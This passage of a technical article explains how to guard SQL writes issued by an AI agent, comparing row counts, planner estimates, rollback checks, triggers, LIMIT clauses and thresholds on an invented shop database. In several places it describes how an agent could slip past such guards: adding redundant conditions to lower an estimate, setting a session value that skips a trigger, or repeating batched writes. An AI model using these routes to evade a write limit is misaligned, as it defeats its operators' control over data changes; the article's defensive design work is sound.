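SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (
  SELECT 1 FROM orders WHERE status='pending' LIMIT 1001
) AS t
```

A result of 1,001 means the write is over the limit, and any lower result is the exact count. The LIMIT has to be inside the subquery. `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status='pending' LIMIT 1001` counts all 180,000 rows because its LIMIT applies to the result, which is a single row.

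How much this saves depends on how many rows match and where they are. The table shows how many rows or index entries the database reads, assuming it scans from the first row when there is no index.

| Condition | Index on `status` | Full count | Bounded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 'pending', 180,000 rows spread evenly | no | 2,000,000 | about 11,100 |
| 'pending', all among the last 200,000 rows | no | 2,000,000 | about 1,801,100 |
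| 'disputed', 3 rows | no | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 'pending', 180,000 rows | yes | 180,000 | 1,001 |
| 'disputed', 3 rows | yes | 3 | 3 |

In the first case, 9% of rows match, so the database finds 1,001 matches after reading about 1,001 / 0.09 ≈ 11,100 rows. The second case is more realistic for a shop, because pending orders are mostly recent and new rows often go at the end of a table. The scan then reads 1.8 million older orders before it reaches the first match. In the third case, fewer than 1,001 rows match, and the database has to read every row to establish that.

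The bounded count therefore mainly speeds up refusals. Without an index, it does little to speed up checks on the small writes that an agent ought to make. For an update that joins tables, the guard can put the LIMIT inside the EXISTS version above, which returns each order once. If it limited the order-item pairs instead, the count for the 600 orders with three items each would reach 1,001, and the guard would refuse the update.

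Stopping the count early also gives the agent less information. "More than 1,000 rows match" is less useful than "180,000 rows match", because a write that is slightly too large needs a different correction from one that covers 9% of the table. After refusing the write, the tool can run the full count with a short time limit so that it can include the total in the error message. If this count fails, it does no harm, because the write has already been refused.

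### When the count runs out of time

A count on a large table needs a time limit, and existing servers set quite different limits for their queries. Postgres Scout and the MCP server from Cockroach Labs, a database company, both default to 30 seconds. The PostgreSQL preview tool described in Glama's *analyze_impact* allows 5 minutes. A guard needs a much shorter limit if the count and the write have to fit into the same tool call.

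The database should enforce the time limit, for example through PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout`. If the limit exists only in the tool's code, the database may keep scanning after the tool stops waiting, and an agent that retries can leave several scans running.

If a count times out, the guard should refuse the write, as it should whenever the count is missing, because many rows may still match. With a bounded count, timeouts often happen on small writes, since `WHERE id > 0` reaches 1,001 rows almost at once, while `status='disputed'` without an index takes a full scan to find three. But counting the 180,000 pending orders at the end of the table would take nearly as long, and a guard that allowed writes after a timeout would let the update close them all.

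The refusal should include a statement that the row count is unknown, so the agent doesn't conclude that its predicate was too broad. It can also list the indexed columns. If the agent adds a condition on an indexed date column, the database has fewer rows to search, and the next count may finish in time. For writes that can't use an index, the tool can run the statement in a transaction and roll it back. According to the description in Glama's *mutation dry run*, this is more accurate than the same server's ordinary preview, but the database has to perform the write as well as the search.

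## Using the database's own estimate instead of a count

Before a database runs a statement, its optimizer (called the planner in PostgreSQL) predicts how many rows the statement will find, so that it can choose a fast way to find them. A guard can get this prediction with EXPLAIN, usually within milliseconds, because the optimizer works from stored statistics and doesn't read the matching rows. The prediction may be nearly exact or wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the output doesn't show how accurate it is.

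### What EXPLAIN returns

EXPLAIN prints a plan, which is a tree of steps called nodes. The plan below, from PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, is for a query on a test table of 10,000 rows. It leaves out the cost and the average row size, which EXPLAIN also prints for each node:

```
EXPLAIN SELECT * FROM tenk1 WHERE unique1 < 7000;

 Seq Scan on tenk1  (rows=7000)
   Filter: (unique1 < 7000)
```

The plan has a single node, a sequential scan, which reads all 10,000 rows and keeps those that match the filter. The `rows` value, 7,000 here, is the planner's estimate of how many rows will match, so it is the right value to compare with the guard's threshold.

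### How the planner predicts the number

PostgreSQL's ANALYZE command takes a random sample of a table, 30,000 rows by default, and stores a summary of each column. The server also runs it in the background from time to time. According to PostgreSQL's *Statistics Used by the Planner*, these summaries are approximate even when they are fresh. For a predicate whose conditions are joined by AND, the planner normally calculates:

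```
estimated rows = N × s1 × s2 × … × sk
```

N is the number of rows in the table, which the planner estimates by scaling the last recorded count by how much the table has grown on disk since then. Each s is the selectivity of one condition, which is the fraction of rows that match it.

PostgreSQL's *Row Estimation Examples* shows where the selectivities come from, using the same table of 10,000 rows:

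- **A common value.** ANALYZE stores a list of each column's most common values and their frequencies. One value in the list has a frequency of 0.003, so the estimate is 10,000 × 0.003 = 30 rows.
- **Any other value.** The ten values in the list cover about 3% of the rows. The planner divides the other 97% evenly among the 666 remaining values, which gives each a selectivity of 0.0014559, or 15 rows.
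- **A range.** ANALYZE also stores a histogram, a list of boundaries that split the column into buckets with equal numbers of rows. The condition `unique1 < 1000` covers the first of ten buckets and a sliver of the second. Its selectivity is 0.100697, so the estimate is 1,007 rows, and the true number is 1,000.

In the invented shop, 'pending' is a common value. A sample of 30,000 orders would contain about 2,700 pending ones, give or take a hundred, so the estimate would usually fall between 173,000 and 187,000. That whole range is far above the threshold of 1,000, so the error makes no difference to the check.

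Old statistics can cause much larger errors. Suppose a nightly job has just moved 150,000 orders to a new status, 'on_hold'. The stored list doesn't contain this value, and the values in it account for the whole column, so the planner predicts one row. By default, the background ANALYZE doesn't run until about 10% of the table has changed, which is 200,000 rows here, so the estimate could stay wrong for days. If a user asks an agent to cancel the orders on hold, a guard that relies on this one-row estimate will let the agent cancel all 150,000.

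### Conditions that match the same rows

Multiplying the selectivities is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that a row that meets one is no more or less likely to meet the others. Suppose all the shop's orders to Norway go through one carrier, which delivers nowhere else. Norway accounts for 2% of the orders, and an agent writes:

```
UPDATE orders SET status='closed'
WHERE country='NO' AND carrier='Fjordpost'
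```

Each condition matches 2% of the 2,000,000 rows, and both match the same 40,000. The planner estimates 2,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 800 rows. That is below the threshold of 1,000, so the guard allows the write, which changes 40,000 rows, 50 times the estimate.

If the agent adds `AND currency='NOK'`, which matches exactly the same orders, the estimate drops to 16, but the statement still changes 40,000 rows. After the guard refuses a write, an agent could get under the threshold by adding redundant conditions.

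Real columns often overlap like this. Citus Data's *The Postgres 10 feature you didn't know about* (2018) describes a table of 10,000,000 rows in which the second column is the first divided by ten. The planner multiplied selectivities of 0.001 and 0.01 and predicted 100 rows, but about 10,000 matched because every row that met the first condition also met the second. In the PostgreSQL manual's table of American postcodes, Washington and DC appear together in 0.35% of the sampled rows, but multiplying their separate frequencies gives 0.0027%, about 128 times too low.

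The estimate can also be far too high when a query's conditions are rarely true of the same row. Suppose 85% of the shop's orders have a delivery date and 9% are pending. For `status='pending' AND delivered_at IS NOT NULL`, the planner predicts 153,000 rows. The true number might be 12, all delivered orders whose status nobody updated. Correcting those 12 is a sensible job for an agent, but a guard that relies on the estimate would block it.

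A database administrator can reduce these errors by telling PostgreSQL which columns to analyse together:

```
CREATE STATISTICS order_routes (mcv) ON country, carrier FROM orders;
ANALYZE orders;
```

ANALYZE then also stores the most common combinations of country and carrier. The combination of Norway and its carrier makes up 2% of the table, so it would almost certainly be in the list, and the estimate would be close to 40,000.

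Another type of extended statistics, `dependencies`, records how far one column determines another. It takes less space but works only for conditions that compare a column with fixed values, not for ranges or text patterns. The planner also assumes that the values can occur together. In PostgreSQL's example, it ignores the city in a search for San Francisco with the postcode 90210, although no row has that combination.

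PostgreSQL doesn't create these statistics automatically because there are too many combinations of columns. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs. An administrator can create statistics for the pairs that the shop's own application uses, but an agent writes new predicates for each request. PostgreSQL's developers are still working on row estimates that involve several columns. In August, a patch by Bonnefoy (2026), in *Improve row estimation with multi-column unique indexes*, was awaiting review for version 20.

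### How large the errors are in practice

Database researchers measure an estimate by its q-error, the factor by which it differs from the true number:

```
q-error = max(estimate / true number, true number / estimate)
```

A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. If the true number is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have a q-error of 10. The estimate for the Norwegian orders has a q-error of 50.

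In the classic 2015 study *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues loaded a film database into five database systems, three of them anonymous commercial products, and wrote 113 queries that a film enthusiast might ask. They compared each system's estimates with the true numbers from `SELECT COUNT(*)`. The results for the 629 selections on a single table are the most relevant to a guard, because an ordinary UPDATE or DELETE also selects rows from one table.

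| System | Median q-error | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.00 | 2.08 | 6.10 | 207 |
| System A | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 43.4 |
| System B | 1.00 | 6.03 | 30.2 | 104,000 |
| System C | 1.06 | 1,677 | 5,367 | 20,471 |
| HyPer | 1.02 | 4.47 | 8.00 | 2,084 |

At least half of PostgreSQL's estimates were nearly exact, but one in twenty was wrong by a factor of about six or more. An error that large could make a write that changes 6,000 rows look like one that changes fewer than 1,000. The q-error doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates, so the table doesn't show how many bad writes a guard would have allowed. The queries came from researchers rather than agents and ran on PostgreSQL 9.4, which is long out of support, but the current manual still describes the same multiplication, so this source of error remains.

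Estimates get worse when a statement joins tables. In PostgreSQL, 16% of the estimates for one join were wrong by a factor of ten or more, rising to 32% for two joins and 52% for three. Most of the systems tended to predict too few rows. Leis and colleagues also found a query with two joins for which PostgreSQL predicted 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows, depending only on how they ordered its tables and conditions. The true number was 2,600. A guard with a threshold of 1,000 rows would have allowed a write to all 2,600 under any of the four estimates.

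Ten years later, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues wrote in *Still Asking* (2025) that estimation remains unsolved. Their group had recently found that optimizers predicted too many rows on a newer set of queries as the number of joins grew, whereas they had predicted too few on the film queries. Because the errors go in both directions, it is hard to fix a guard by multiplying every estimate by the same safety factor.

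Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to predict row counts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared such models in *Learned Cardinality Estimation* because modern databases had estimation errors above 10,000 on some queries. Leis and colleagues report that the models lower the q-error on benchmarks. However, the models take a lot of computation to train and run, adapt poorly when the data changes and can fail unpredictably, and few database products use them.

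### Counting in a sample

HyPer, one of the five systems in the 2015 study, keeps 1,000 random rows from each table and runs the whole predicate on them. *Cardinality Estimation Done Right* (Leis, Radke and colleagues, 2017) recommends this approach because it works even when conditions overlap. The sample contains real combinations of values, so the database doesn't need to assume the conditions are independent.

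A guard can do something similar in PostgreSQL:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders TABLESAMPLE SYSTEM (1)
WHERE country='NO' AND carrier='Fjordpost'
```

This query reads a random 1% of the table's pages, the blocks in which the database stores rows, and the guard multiplies the number of matching rows by 100. For the Norwegian orders, the query would find about 400 rows, giving an estimate of 40,000. The query reads current data, so the estimate also reflects the 150,000 orders the nightly job has just put on hold.

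Samples work poorly for rare values. In the 2015 study, HyPer's larger errors came mostly from conditions that matched about one row in 100,000 or fewer, because the sample often contained no matching rows. The shop's threshold of 1,000 rows is 0.05% of its table. A write of that size would have about ten rows in the 1% sample, and finding five or fifteen wouldn't be unusual. A sampled count can therefore show that a write of 40,000 rows is over the threshold, but it can't reliably distinguish 700 rows from 1,300.

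### The zero at the top of a PostgreSQL plan

For an UPDATE or DELETE, the number at the top of PostgreSQL's plan isn't the one a guard needs. This is the manual's plan for an UPDATE of 100 rows, reduced to its nodes and their row estimates:

```
Update on tenk1  (rows=0)
  ->  Bitmap Heap Scan on tenk1  (rows=100)
        ->  Bitmap Index Scan on tenk1_unique1  (rows=100)
```

The lower nodes find the rows and pass them up to the Update node, which changes them. The Update node passes nothing on, so its `rows` value is 0. A guard that reads the top line compares 0 with its threshold and allows every write.

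Older versions of PostgreSQL showed the expected number of rows in the top node. In January 2021, Tsunakawa, a developer at Fujitsu, asked on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list whether the new zero was a bug. Munro (2021) replied in *Re* that he had made the change deliberately in October 2020. Without a RETURNING clause, which makes a write return the changed rows, an Update node produces no output, so zero is the correct estimate. With RETURNING, the top node still shows a nonzero number.

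The change first appeared in version 14, so a guard written for version 13 could stop working after an upgrade without any error message. The current manual still says that the top-level estimate should ideally approximate the number of rows "returned, updated, or deleted", which could mislead someone writing a new guard. Tests with small writes won't reveal the mistake, because those writes should pass anyway, so the guard needs a test with a write that it must refuse.

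The guard should request the plan as JSON, which is easier for a program to read than text, and take the `Plan Rows` value of the node directly below the Update or Delete. Nodes further down can give a number that is too small. If the table has several partitions, PostgreSQL adds an Append node that combines the scans of each partition. In the manual's example, the Append node shows 3 rows and each of the three scans below it shows 1.

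The first child in the JSON isn't always the right one either. The earlier spring discount statement, `UPDATE orders SET discount=(SELECT rate FROM discounts WHERE code='SPRING')`, has a nested query that PostgreSQL runs once, and the plan lists it before the scan of `orders`. The first child might therefore show 1 row when the statement changes 2,000,000. The guard should use the child whose `Parent Relationship` is `Outer`.

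A simpler method is to run `EXPLAIN` on a `SELECT` with the same predicate, which the guard has to build for its exact count anyway. The top node of the plan then shows the estimated number of rows. The query must be `SELECT 1 FROM orders WHERE …`, because `SELECT COUNT(*)` returns a single row, so its top node shows `rows=1` for any predicate.

### EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the write

PostgreSQL has three commands with similar names. `ANALYZE` collects statistics and `EXPLAIN` shows a plan, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` executes the statement and reports actual row counts alongside the estimates. Running it on an UPDATE therefore changes the rows. If the invented shop's tool runs `EXPLAIN ANALYZE UPDATE orders SET status='closed' WHERE status='pending'` to find out how many rows the update would affect, it will close 180,000 orders before it gets the answer.

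PostgreSQL's manual suggests wrapping such a command in a transaction and rolling it back, but that is far slower than a plain EXPLAIN.

An agent may also send `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, perhaps to check a statement before running it. A tool that treats everything beginning with EXPLAIN as a read would execute the write without counting its rows. The tool's parser must check for the ANALYZE option and apply the guard to the statement inside. The tool can also run EXPLAIN in a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL allows a plain EXPLAIN of an UPDATE but rejects `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`.

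### What MySQL's columns mean

MySQL's EXPLAIN also has a `rows` column, but MySQL's manual defines it differently, as the estimated number of rows the server will examine. If `status` has no index, an UPDATE of the shop's three disputed orders examines the whole table, so `rows` is about 2,000,000. A guard that compared this number with its threshold would refuse almost every write that can't use an index.

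The `filtered` column, as MySQL's *condition filtering* explains, is a percentage that reflects the conditions the server checks after finding the rows. A value of 100 means that these conditions remove nothing. The estimated number of matching rows is therefore:

```
estimated rows = rows × filtered / 100
```

Even this number may not be based on the values in the column. For an equality condition on a column without an index or a histogram, MySQL assumes that 10% of the rows match. It would estimate about 200,000 rows for both 'pending', which matches 180,000, and 'disputed', which matches three.

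Both columns describe the search for rows, not the changes that follow. As in PostgreSQL, the guard should run EXPLAIN on a SELECT with the same predicate, because the formula is meant for read queries. MySQL's *Bug #59195 Change "rows" to "est rows" in explain output* (2010) argued that the name `rows` confuses customers, who may take the estimate for an actual number. The manual for version 9.0 still uses that name.

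### Refusing on an estimate, allowing only on a count

A guard shouldn't allow a write just because the estimated row count is low. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. The estimate for the Norwegian orders is 50 times too low, so the shop would need a threshold below 800 to stop that write. With a third overlapping condition, the threshold would have to be below 16, and the guard would then refuse many ordinary writes.

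An estimate is more useful as a quick first check that refuses writes far above the threshold. Every other write goes on to the exact count, or to the bounded version that stops at 1,001. For the shop, this could look as follows:

```
estimate = planner_estimate(query)
if estimate > 100000 and the predicate has at most one condition:
    return refuse("about " + estimate + " rows match, by estimate")
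n = bounded_count(query, limit = 1001)
if n is unknown or n > 1000:
    return refuse(...)
return run(sql, params)
```

The limit for estimates is a hundred times the threshold because some estimates are only guesses. If an agent looks up one order with `lower(code)='a-81734'`, PostgreSQL normally has no statistics on the result of `lower` and assumes that 0.5% of the table matches, which is 10,000 rows. The single-condition rule exists because the estimate for a predicate with several conditions can be far too high. The table shows the results for the examples in this section.

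| Condition | Estimate | True number | First check | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `status='pending'` | about 180,000 | 180,000 | refuses | not needed |
| Norway and its carrier | 800 | 40,000 | passes it on | refuses |
| `status='on_hold'`, old statistics | 1 | 150,000 | passes it on | refuses |
| Pending but delivered | 153,000 | 12 | passes it on | allows |
| `lower(code)='a-81734'` | 10,000 | 1 | passes it on | allows |

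The first check can still refuse a harmless write when the statistics are old. If staff have just closed all but 30 of the pending orders, the planner may still estimate 180,000 rows until the next ANALYZE. The refusal should label the number as an estimate. Somebody can then run ANALYZE, which is quick because it reads only a sample, and the agent can retry the write.

How much time the first check saves depends on where the matching rows are. If the pending orders are spread evenly through the table, the bounded count stops early anyway, and the estimate saves almost nothing. If they are all at the end, the estimate avoids a long scan. A shop whose counts nearly always finish in a fraction of a second can leave out the first check. It may still want to run EXPLAIN after a refusal to tell the agent roughly how many rows match, since this is faster than a full count.

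## Enforcing the limit while the write runs

An exact count and a planner estimate both predict how many rows a write will affect. A tool can instead run the write inside a transaction, read the actual number of affected rows, and then decide whether to commit.

### Running the write and reading the result

In the invented shop, this works as follows.

1. The tool sends `BEGIN`, which opens a transaction.
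2. It sends the agent's UPDATE unchanged. The database closes 180,000 orders inside the transaction and reports 180,000 affected rows.
3. The tool compares that number with the threshold of 1,000.
4. The number is too high, so the tool sends `ROLLBACK`, and all 180,000 orders are pending again. For 1,000 rows or fewer, it would send `COMMIT`.
5. The tool returns a refusal with the number and a note that the database has undone the changes. Without the note, the agent might write a second UPDATE to reverse them.

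For the table being changed, this number is more reliable than a prior count. It comes from the write itself, so the tool doesn't need a second query that could differ in its joins, parameters or row-level security. It also covers an `INSERT … SELECT`. The transaction keeps the changed rows locked, so no other program can alter them before the commit. A trial write also reveals errors that a count can't, such as a constraint violation. The dry-run tool on Glama's page returns these errors along with the data before and after the change.

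The tool still has to parse the statement. If the agent sends `UPDATE …; COMMIT` and the tool passes it on as one string, the database may commit before the tool has seen the number. PostgreSQL's WITH clause causes a different problem:

```
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING id)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM gone
```

This statement deletes 2,000,000 orders, but PostgreSQL reports a row count of 1 because it counts only the row returned by the main SELECT. The tool should refuse any statement with a write inside its WITH clause.

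A lost connection can also defeat the check. MySQL's command-line program automatically reconnects once and resends the statement, but by then the server has rolled back the old transaction and dropped the session's settings. The resent UPDATE runs outside any transaction and commits at once. A tool should turn off automatic reconnection and report the write as failed.

Panaversity's *Reading Writes and Transactions Safely*, a lesson on checking SQL written by an agent, teaches a manual version. The learner has the agent run its write between BEGIN and ROLLBACK, checks the affected rows and a sample of the new values, and then repeats the block with COMMIT in place of ROLLBACK. The learner must also stop the agent if it tries to commit early. In a tool, ordinary code should send the COMMIT rather than the agent.

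### What it costs to undo 180,000 changes

The database performs the entire bad write before the tool rejects it. Meanwhile, any other program that tries to change one of the 180,000 orders has to wait. A customer paying for a pending order might see the payment page hang. Once a single statement holds about 5,000 row locks, SQL Server usually locks the whole table instead, which blocks changes to every other order too.

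MySQL then has to reverse the changes row by row. According to Huawei Cloud's *Intercepting Write Transactions During the Optimization Phase*, a rollback typically takes as long as the original write and holds the locks throughout. In one of its examples, an UPDATE of 32,275 rows took 43.55 seconds. At that speed, the shop's UPDATE would take about four minutes, and undoing it would take another four. Many servers are far faster, but the time still grows with the number of rows.

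PostgreSQL rolls back almost instantly because it still has the old version of every row, but a clean-up process later has to remove 180,000 useless new versions. Even if the transaction ends in a rollback, PostgreSQL records its changes in the write-ahead log, which replicas (live copies on other servers) use to update themselves. *Document efficient self-joins / UPDATE LIMIT techniques*, a message on the pgsql-hackers mailing list, says that one very large transaction can lock too many rows, flood this log so that replicas fall behind, or leave other programs short of disk capacity.

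A tool can avoid most of this by running the bounded count first and refusing the 180,000-row UPDATE before the database changes anything. The check on affected rows then only has to catch writes whose count was wrong or out of date.

If a transaction stays open while a person decides whether to approve the write, it also holds its locks for that whole time, which could be ten minutes. To avoid this, the PostgreSQL server on Socket's page always rolls back its trial write immediately and runs the statement again after approval. An approved write of 700 rows runs twice, but it holds no locks while the person reads the request.

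### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores only what the database stores. If a trigger on `orders` called an outside mail service whenever an order closed, customers would still get 180,000 e-mails after the tool undid all 180,000 changes. According to the documentation on Socket's page, developers should treat even a preview as having side effects if the table has such a trigger.

*Cordon* (2026), a transaction design for agents that use tools, deals with this by holding outside effects back until the commit. Once an effect has left the system, the design can only record it or compensate for it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's whole task, rolling back its effects or compensating for them if the task doesn't meet its conditions. The shop could have the trigger write each e-mail to an ordinary `outbox` table and a separate program send the e-mails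 after the commit. A rollback would then also remove the unsent e-mails.

Some statements end the transaction themselves. MySQL commits the open transaction before most schema changes and before TRUNCATE. PolicyLayer lists a MySQL tool, `test_execute`, that runs any statement and then rolls back, and warns that schema changes may not be fully safe to roll back. An agent that used it to test `TRUNCATE orders` could empty the table. PostgreSQL can roll back both schema changes and TRUNCATE. CockroachDB has a setting, `autocommit_before_ddl`, that makes a schema change commit the open transaction first, according to Cockroach Labs. A tool that relies on rollback should therefore accept only INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, and refuse other changes or send them to a person. It should also check which storage engine a MySQL table uses, because the old MyISAM engine ignores ROLLBACK.

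### The same check as a trigger

The database can make the decision itself. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Can you prevent deletes and inserts without a WHERE clause from running?* gives the code of a SQL Server trigger that runs after every UPDATE or DELETE on a table, but before the commit. It compares the number of affected rows with the size of the table:

```
UPDATE:  affected rows × 100 / rows in the table
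DELETE:  affected rows × 100 / (rows left + affected rows)
```

The second formula adds the affected rows back because they have already left the table. If the result is 98 or more, the trigger rolls the transaction back. The limit is 98 rather than 100 because the system view that supplies the table's size may be slightly out of date. On a test table of 100 rows, the trigger undid an UPDATE and a DELETE without WHERE clauses. It allowed an UPDATE of 97 rows and a `DELETE TOP (97)`.

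On the shop's tables, this trigger would make the wrong decision both times. The agent's UPDATE affects 9% of `orders`, so it would pass, while turning on free shipping in all five rows of `settings` comes to 100% and would fail. A percentage suits the original purpose of catching a forgotten WHERE clause. For the shop's threshold, the trigger needs a fixed number:

```
CREATE TRIGGER dbo.limit_rows ON dbo.orders
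AFTER UPDATE, DELETE AS
IF (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM deleted) > 1000
BEGIN
  ROLLBACK;
  THROW 50000, 'More than 1000 rows; changes undone', 1;
END
```

Here `deleted` is a temporary table in which SQL Server keeps the old version of each updated or deleted row. PostgreSQL triggers can do the same, but MySQL runs a trigger once per row and doesn't give it the total.

Unlike a check in the tool, the trigger covers every client, so it fires even on an UPDATE that the agent sends from the command line without `execute_sql`. Kalumin and Deshpande call the database the last point at which a bad write "can be deterministically stopped". They also point out that a trigger that checks other rows can miss a change that another transaction hasn't committed. The row-count trigger doesn't have this problem, because it counts only the rows changed by the statement that fired it.

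The trigger also covers clients that the shop doesn't want to restrict. The nightly job that puts 150,000 orders on hold would fail every night. One reader of the Brent Ozar post skips his triggers by setting a session value that they check, but an agent that can run any SQL could set the same value. It is safer for the trigger to check which database account is connected and apply the limit only to the agent's account. That account must not have permission to disable the trigger. It shouldn't be able to truncate the table either, because TRUNCATE doesn't fire a DELETE trigger.

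Database administrators have argued about such triggers for years. Shehzad published one in 2009 in *Prevent accidental update or delete commands of all rows*. Microsoft's *Using triggers to protect your database from developers* rejects the idea, and the 98% trigger was offered half as a joke, with a warning about slow rollbacks and blocking. These are good reasons not to rely on a trigger for everyday checks. But if a tool already counts the rows first, the trigger would fire only when something has bypassed the tool or made it miscount, and a slow rollback is then much better than restoring the database from a backup.

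### Limits built into the database

Some databases, such as CockroachDB, have a setting that limits rows written. CockroachDB's `transaction_rows_written_err` makes a transaction fail if it writes more than a set number of rows. The limit applies to the whole transaction, so an agent can't get around it by splitting a write into several statements before one commit. The default is 0, which means no limit. A client can change the value for its own session, so the tool has to block that SET statement, as with MySQL's safe-updates mode.

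PlanetScale, which hosts databases, stops any query that updates or deletes more than 100,000 rows. The limit is meant to keep the server responsive, so it is far too high to protect data from an agent. It would stop the shop's UPDATE of 180,000 orders but allow one that changed 90,000 rows. PlanetScale's advice for this error is to work in smaller batches, and an agent that followed it would still close all the orders.

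Huawei Cloud's MySQL service checks before the write runs, which avoids the rollback but usually means relying only on the optimizer's estimate. The name of its `PRECISE` mode is misleading, because in that mode the server lets a write run if it can't get a row count it treats as accurate. With a limit of 22,223 rows, Huawei Cloud's example UPDATE changed 32,275 rows in `PRECISE` mode, while `ESTIMATED` mode blocked it. The lowest limit a customer can set is 10,000 rows.

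### LIMIT and TOP on the write

A tool can also put the limit into the statement. MySQL accepts `LIMIT 1000` at the end of an UPDATE or DELETE, and SQL Server has `UPDATE TOP (1000)`. PostgreSQL has neither, and Christensen's *Simulating UPDATE or DELETE with LIMIT in Postgres* shows the resulting syntax error. The PostgreSQL documentation suggests selecting a limited number of rows in a WITH clause and joining the UPDATE to them.

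A `LIMIT` clause caps the damage without a count or a rollback, but it doesn't stop the write. With `LIMIT 1000`, the shop's UPDATE closes 1,000 of the 180,000 pending orders. According to MySQL's *Replication and LIMIT*, the order in which a write reaches its rows "is not defined" unless the statement has an ORDER BY. If 600 of the pending orders are last week's abandoned ones and the database picks rows evenly across the whole set, the UPDATE closes about three of those and 997 others. The limit can also cut a correct write short. If the agent had added the right date and 1,200 orders matched, 200 would stay open.

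In both cases, the database reports 1,000 affected rows and no error, so the agent may well tell the user that the job is done. An agent that notices the round number may repeat the statement. Programmers normally repeat a write that has a LIMIT, because the limit is usually there to split a large job into batches. PostgreSQL's example changes 5,000 rows at a time and has to be run again until no rows remain. At 1,000 rows per call, the shop's agent would close every pending order in 180 calls.

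LIMIT works much better as a way to make the rollback cheap. Vitess' *VTTablet with RBR mode* describes this for Vitess, a system that spreads a MySQL database over many servers. Older versions first ran a subquery to find all the rows, and could refuse the write if there were too many. The newer design puts a LIMIT on the write itself and forces a rollback if the number of affected rows is over the maximum. For the shop, the tool would run this in a transaction:

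```
UPDATE orders SET status='closed' WHERE status='pending' LIMIT 1001
```

If the database reports 1,001 rows, the tool rolls back, and the database undoes 1,001 changes instead of 180,000. If it reports fewer, the LIMIT made no difference, and the tool commits.

In MySQL, this requires the "found rows" connection option. The LIMIT applies to matching rows, but MySQL's default affected-row count includes only rows that changed. Without the option, the earlier request to close all orders from 2019 would stop after 1,001 matching rows but might report only six changes, and the tool would commit an unfinished job. With the option on, MySQL reports 1,001, and the tool rolls back.

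### Trying the write on a copy

A tool can run the write on a copy of the production database and read the affected rows there. Nothing in production waits for a lock, and the result can stay in the copy for as long as somebody wants to examine it. The agent can try several related statements in a row, including schema changes that MySQL couldn't roll back. The shop's small test database doesn't work for this because the same UPDATE matches only 40 rows in it.

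A full copy takes as much storage as the original, and copying a very large database can take hours. Some hosting services offer branches instead. A branch shares the original's stored data and saves only later changes, so it is ready quickly and starts out small, but it still needs a running server. Full copies and branches both contain real customers' data, which the shop has to protect as carefully as the original. Neither can have working credentials for the mail service, or the trial will send real e-mails.

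The trial's row count is exact for the copy, but the copy may be out of date. If the shop copied its database yesterday evening, before the nightly job put 150,000 orders on hold, an UPDATE of the orders on hold would affect no rows in the trial and 150,000 in production. Creating a fresh branch for each write reduces this error but takes extra time. Checking the number of affected rows again in production, before the commit, catches any remaining error.

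When somebody applies a proposed write, PerSQL automatically takes a snapshot just before the write runs. The shop can restore from this snapshot if the write turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't predict the number of rows.

### The methods compared

| Method | Accuracy for the target table | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | exact at the moment of the count, if the guard builds the right query | one extra search, which may read the whole table | rows that start to match before the write runs; statements the guard can't turn into a count |
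| Planner estimate | from nearly exact to wrong by a factor of 100 or more | usually milliseconds | overlapping conditions; values newer than the statistics |
| Run and roll back | the database's own number for this write | the full write, its locks and log, and the undoing if refused | effects outside the database; statements that commit by themselves; changes in other tables |
| `LIMIT 1000` alone | none, but never more than 1,000 rows | very low | wrong rows within the cap; unfinished jobs that look complete |
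| `LIMIT 1001`, then roll back if reached | exact up to 1,000, and "more" above that | at most 1,001 changes to undo, plus the search | the same as run and roll back |
| Trial on a copy | exact for the copy | making and running the copy, and a second run in production | everything that has changed since the copy |

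## Choosing the threshold and answering a refused write

The 1,000-row limit used so far for the invented shop is an arbitrary round number. A better limit depends on the table, how often the agent is wrong, and how much trouble a refusal causes, because many refused writes will turn out to be correct.

### Kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is one fixed number for the whole database. It is easy to explain and test, but it ignores what the tables hold. Suppose the shop also has a table `staff` with 40 rows and a table `page_views` with 30,000,000. A limit of 1,000 rows would let an agent delete every row in `staff` but block the routine removal of old page views.

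A share of the table adapts to its size, though often badly. A limit of 5% allows only two changes in `staff`, which is sensible, but in `orders` it allows 100,000. It would stop the agent's UPDATE of 180,000 pending orders, but not the same mistake in a quieter month with 90,000. The limit also rises as the table grows, even if the agent's jobs stay the same size. In the five-row `settings` table, 5% is a quarter of a row, so the guard refuses every write. A developer can combine the share with a minimum and a maximum:

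```
limit = min(1000, max(10, 5% of the table's rows))
```

This gives 10 rows for `settings` and `staff` and 1,000 for `orders`. It still blocks the clean-up of `page_views`.

The shop can also set a threshold for each table, such as 5 for `settings`, 3 for `staff`, 1,000 for `orders` and 500,000 for `page_views`. These thresholds can reflect facts that aren't in the database, such as which data the shop can easily rebuild. Somebody has to maintain the list, and a new table needs a low default until it has its own entry. The thresholds can also differ by type of write, since a wrong DELETE is usually harder to repair than a wrong INSERT.

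Finally, the tool can require the agent or the user to state the expected number of rows before the write. The PerSQL sample that rejects any write to more than one row works this way, because it looks up a single task by its ID. A stated number can catch small mistakes that pass any reasonable limit. It can also catch a write that matches too few rows, if the tool checks for that.

The table compares the four kinds on five invented writes.

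| Write | Matching rows | 1,000 rows | 5% of table | Number per table | Stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shipping in one country, correct | 1 of 5 | allows | refuses | allows | allows (1) |
| Remove one leaver, predicate too broad | 40 of 40 | allows | refuses | refuses | refuses (1) |
| Close one order, predicate matches all of the customer's | 3 of 2,000,000 | allows | allows | allows | refuses (1) |
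| Close last week's abandoned orders, date missing | 90,000 of 2,000,000 | refuses | allows | refuses | depends on who states it |
| Delete old page views, correct | 300,000 of 30,000,000 | refuses | allows | allows | allows, if somebody knows the number |

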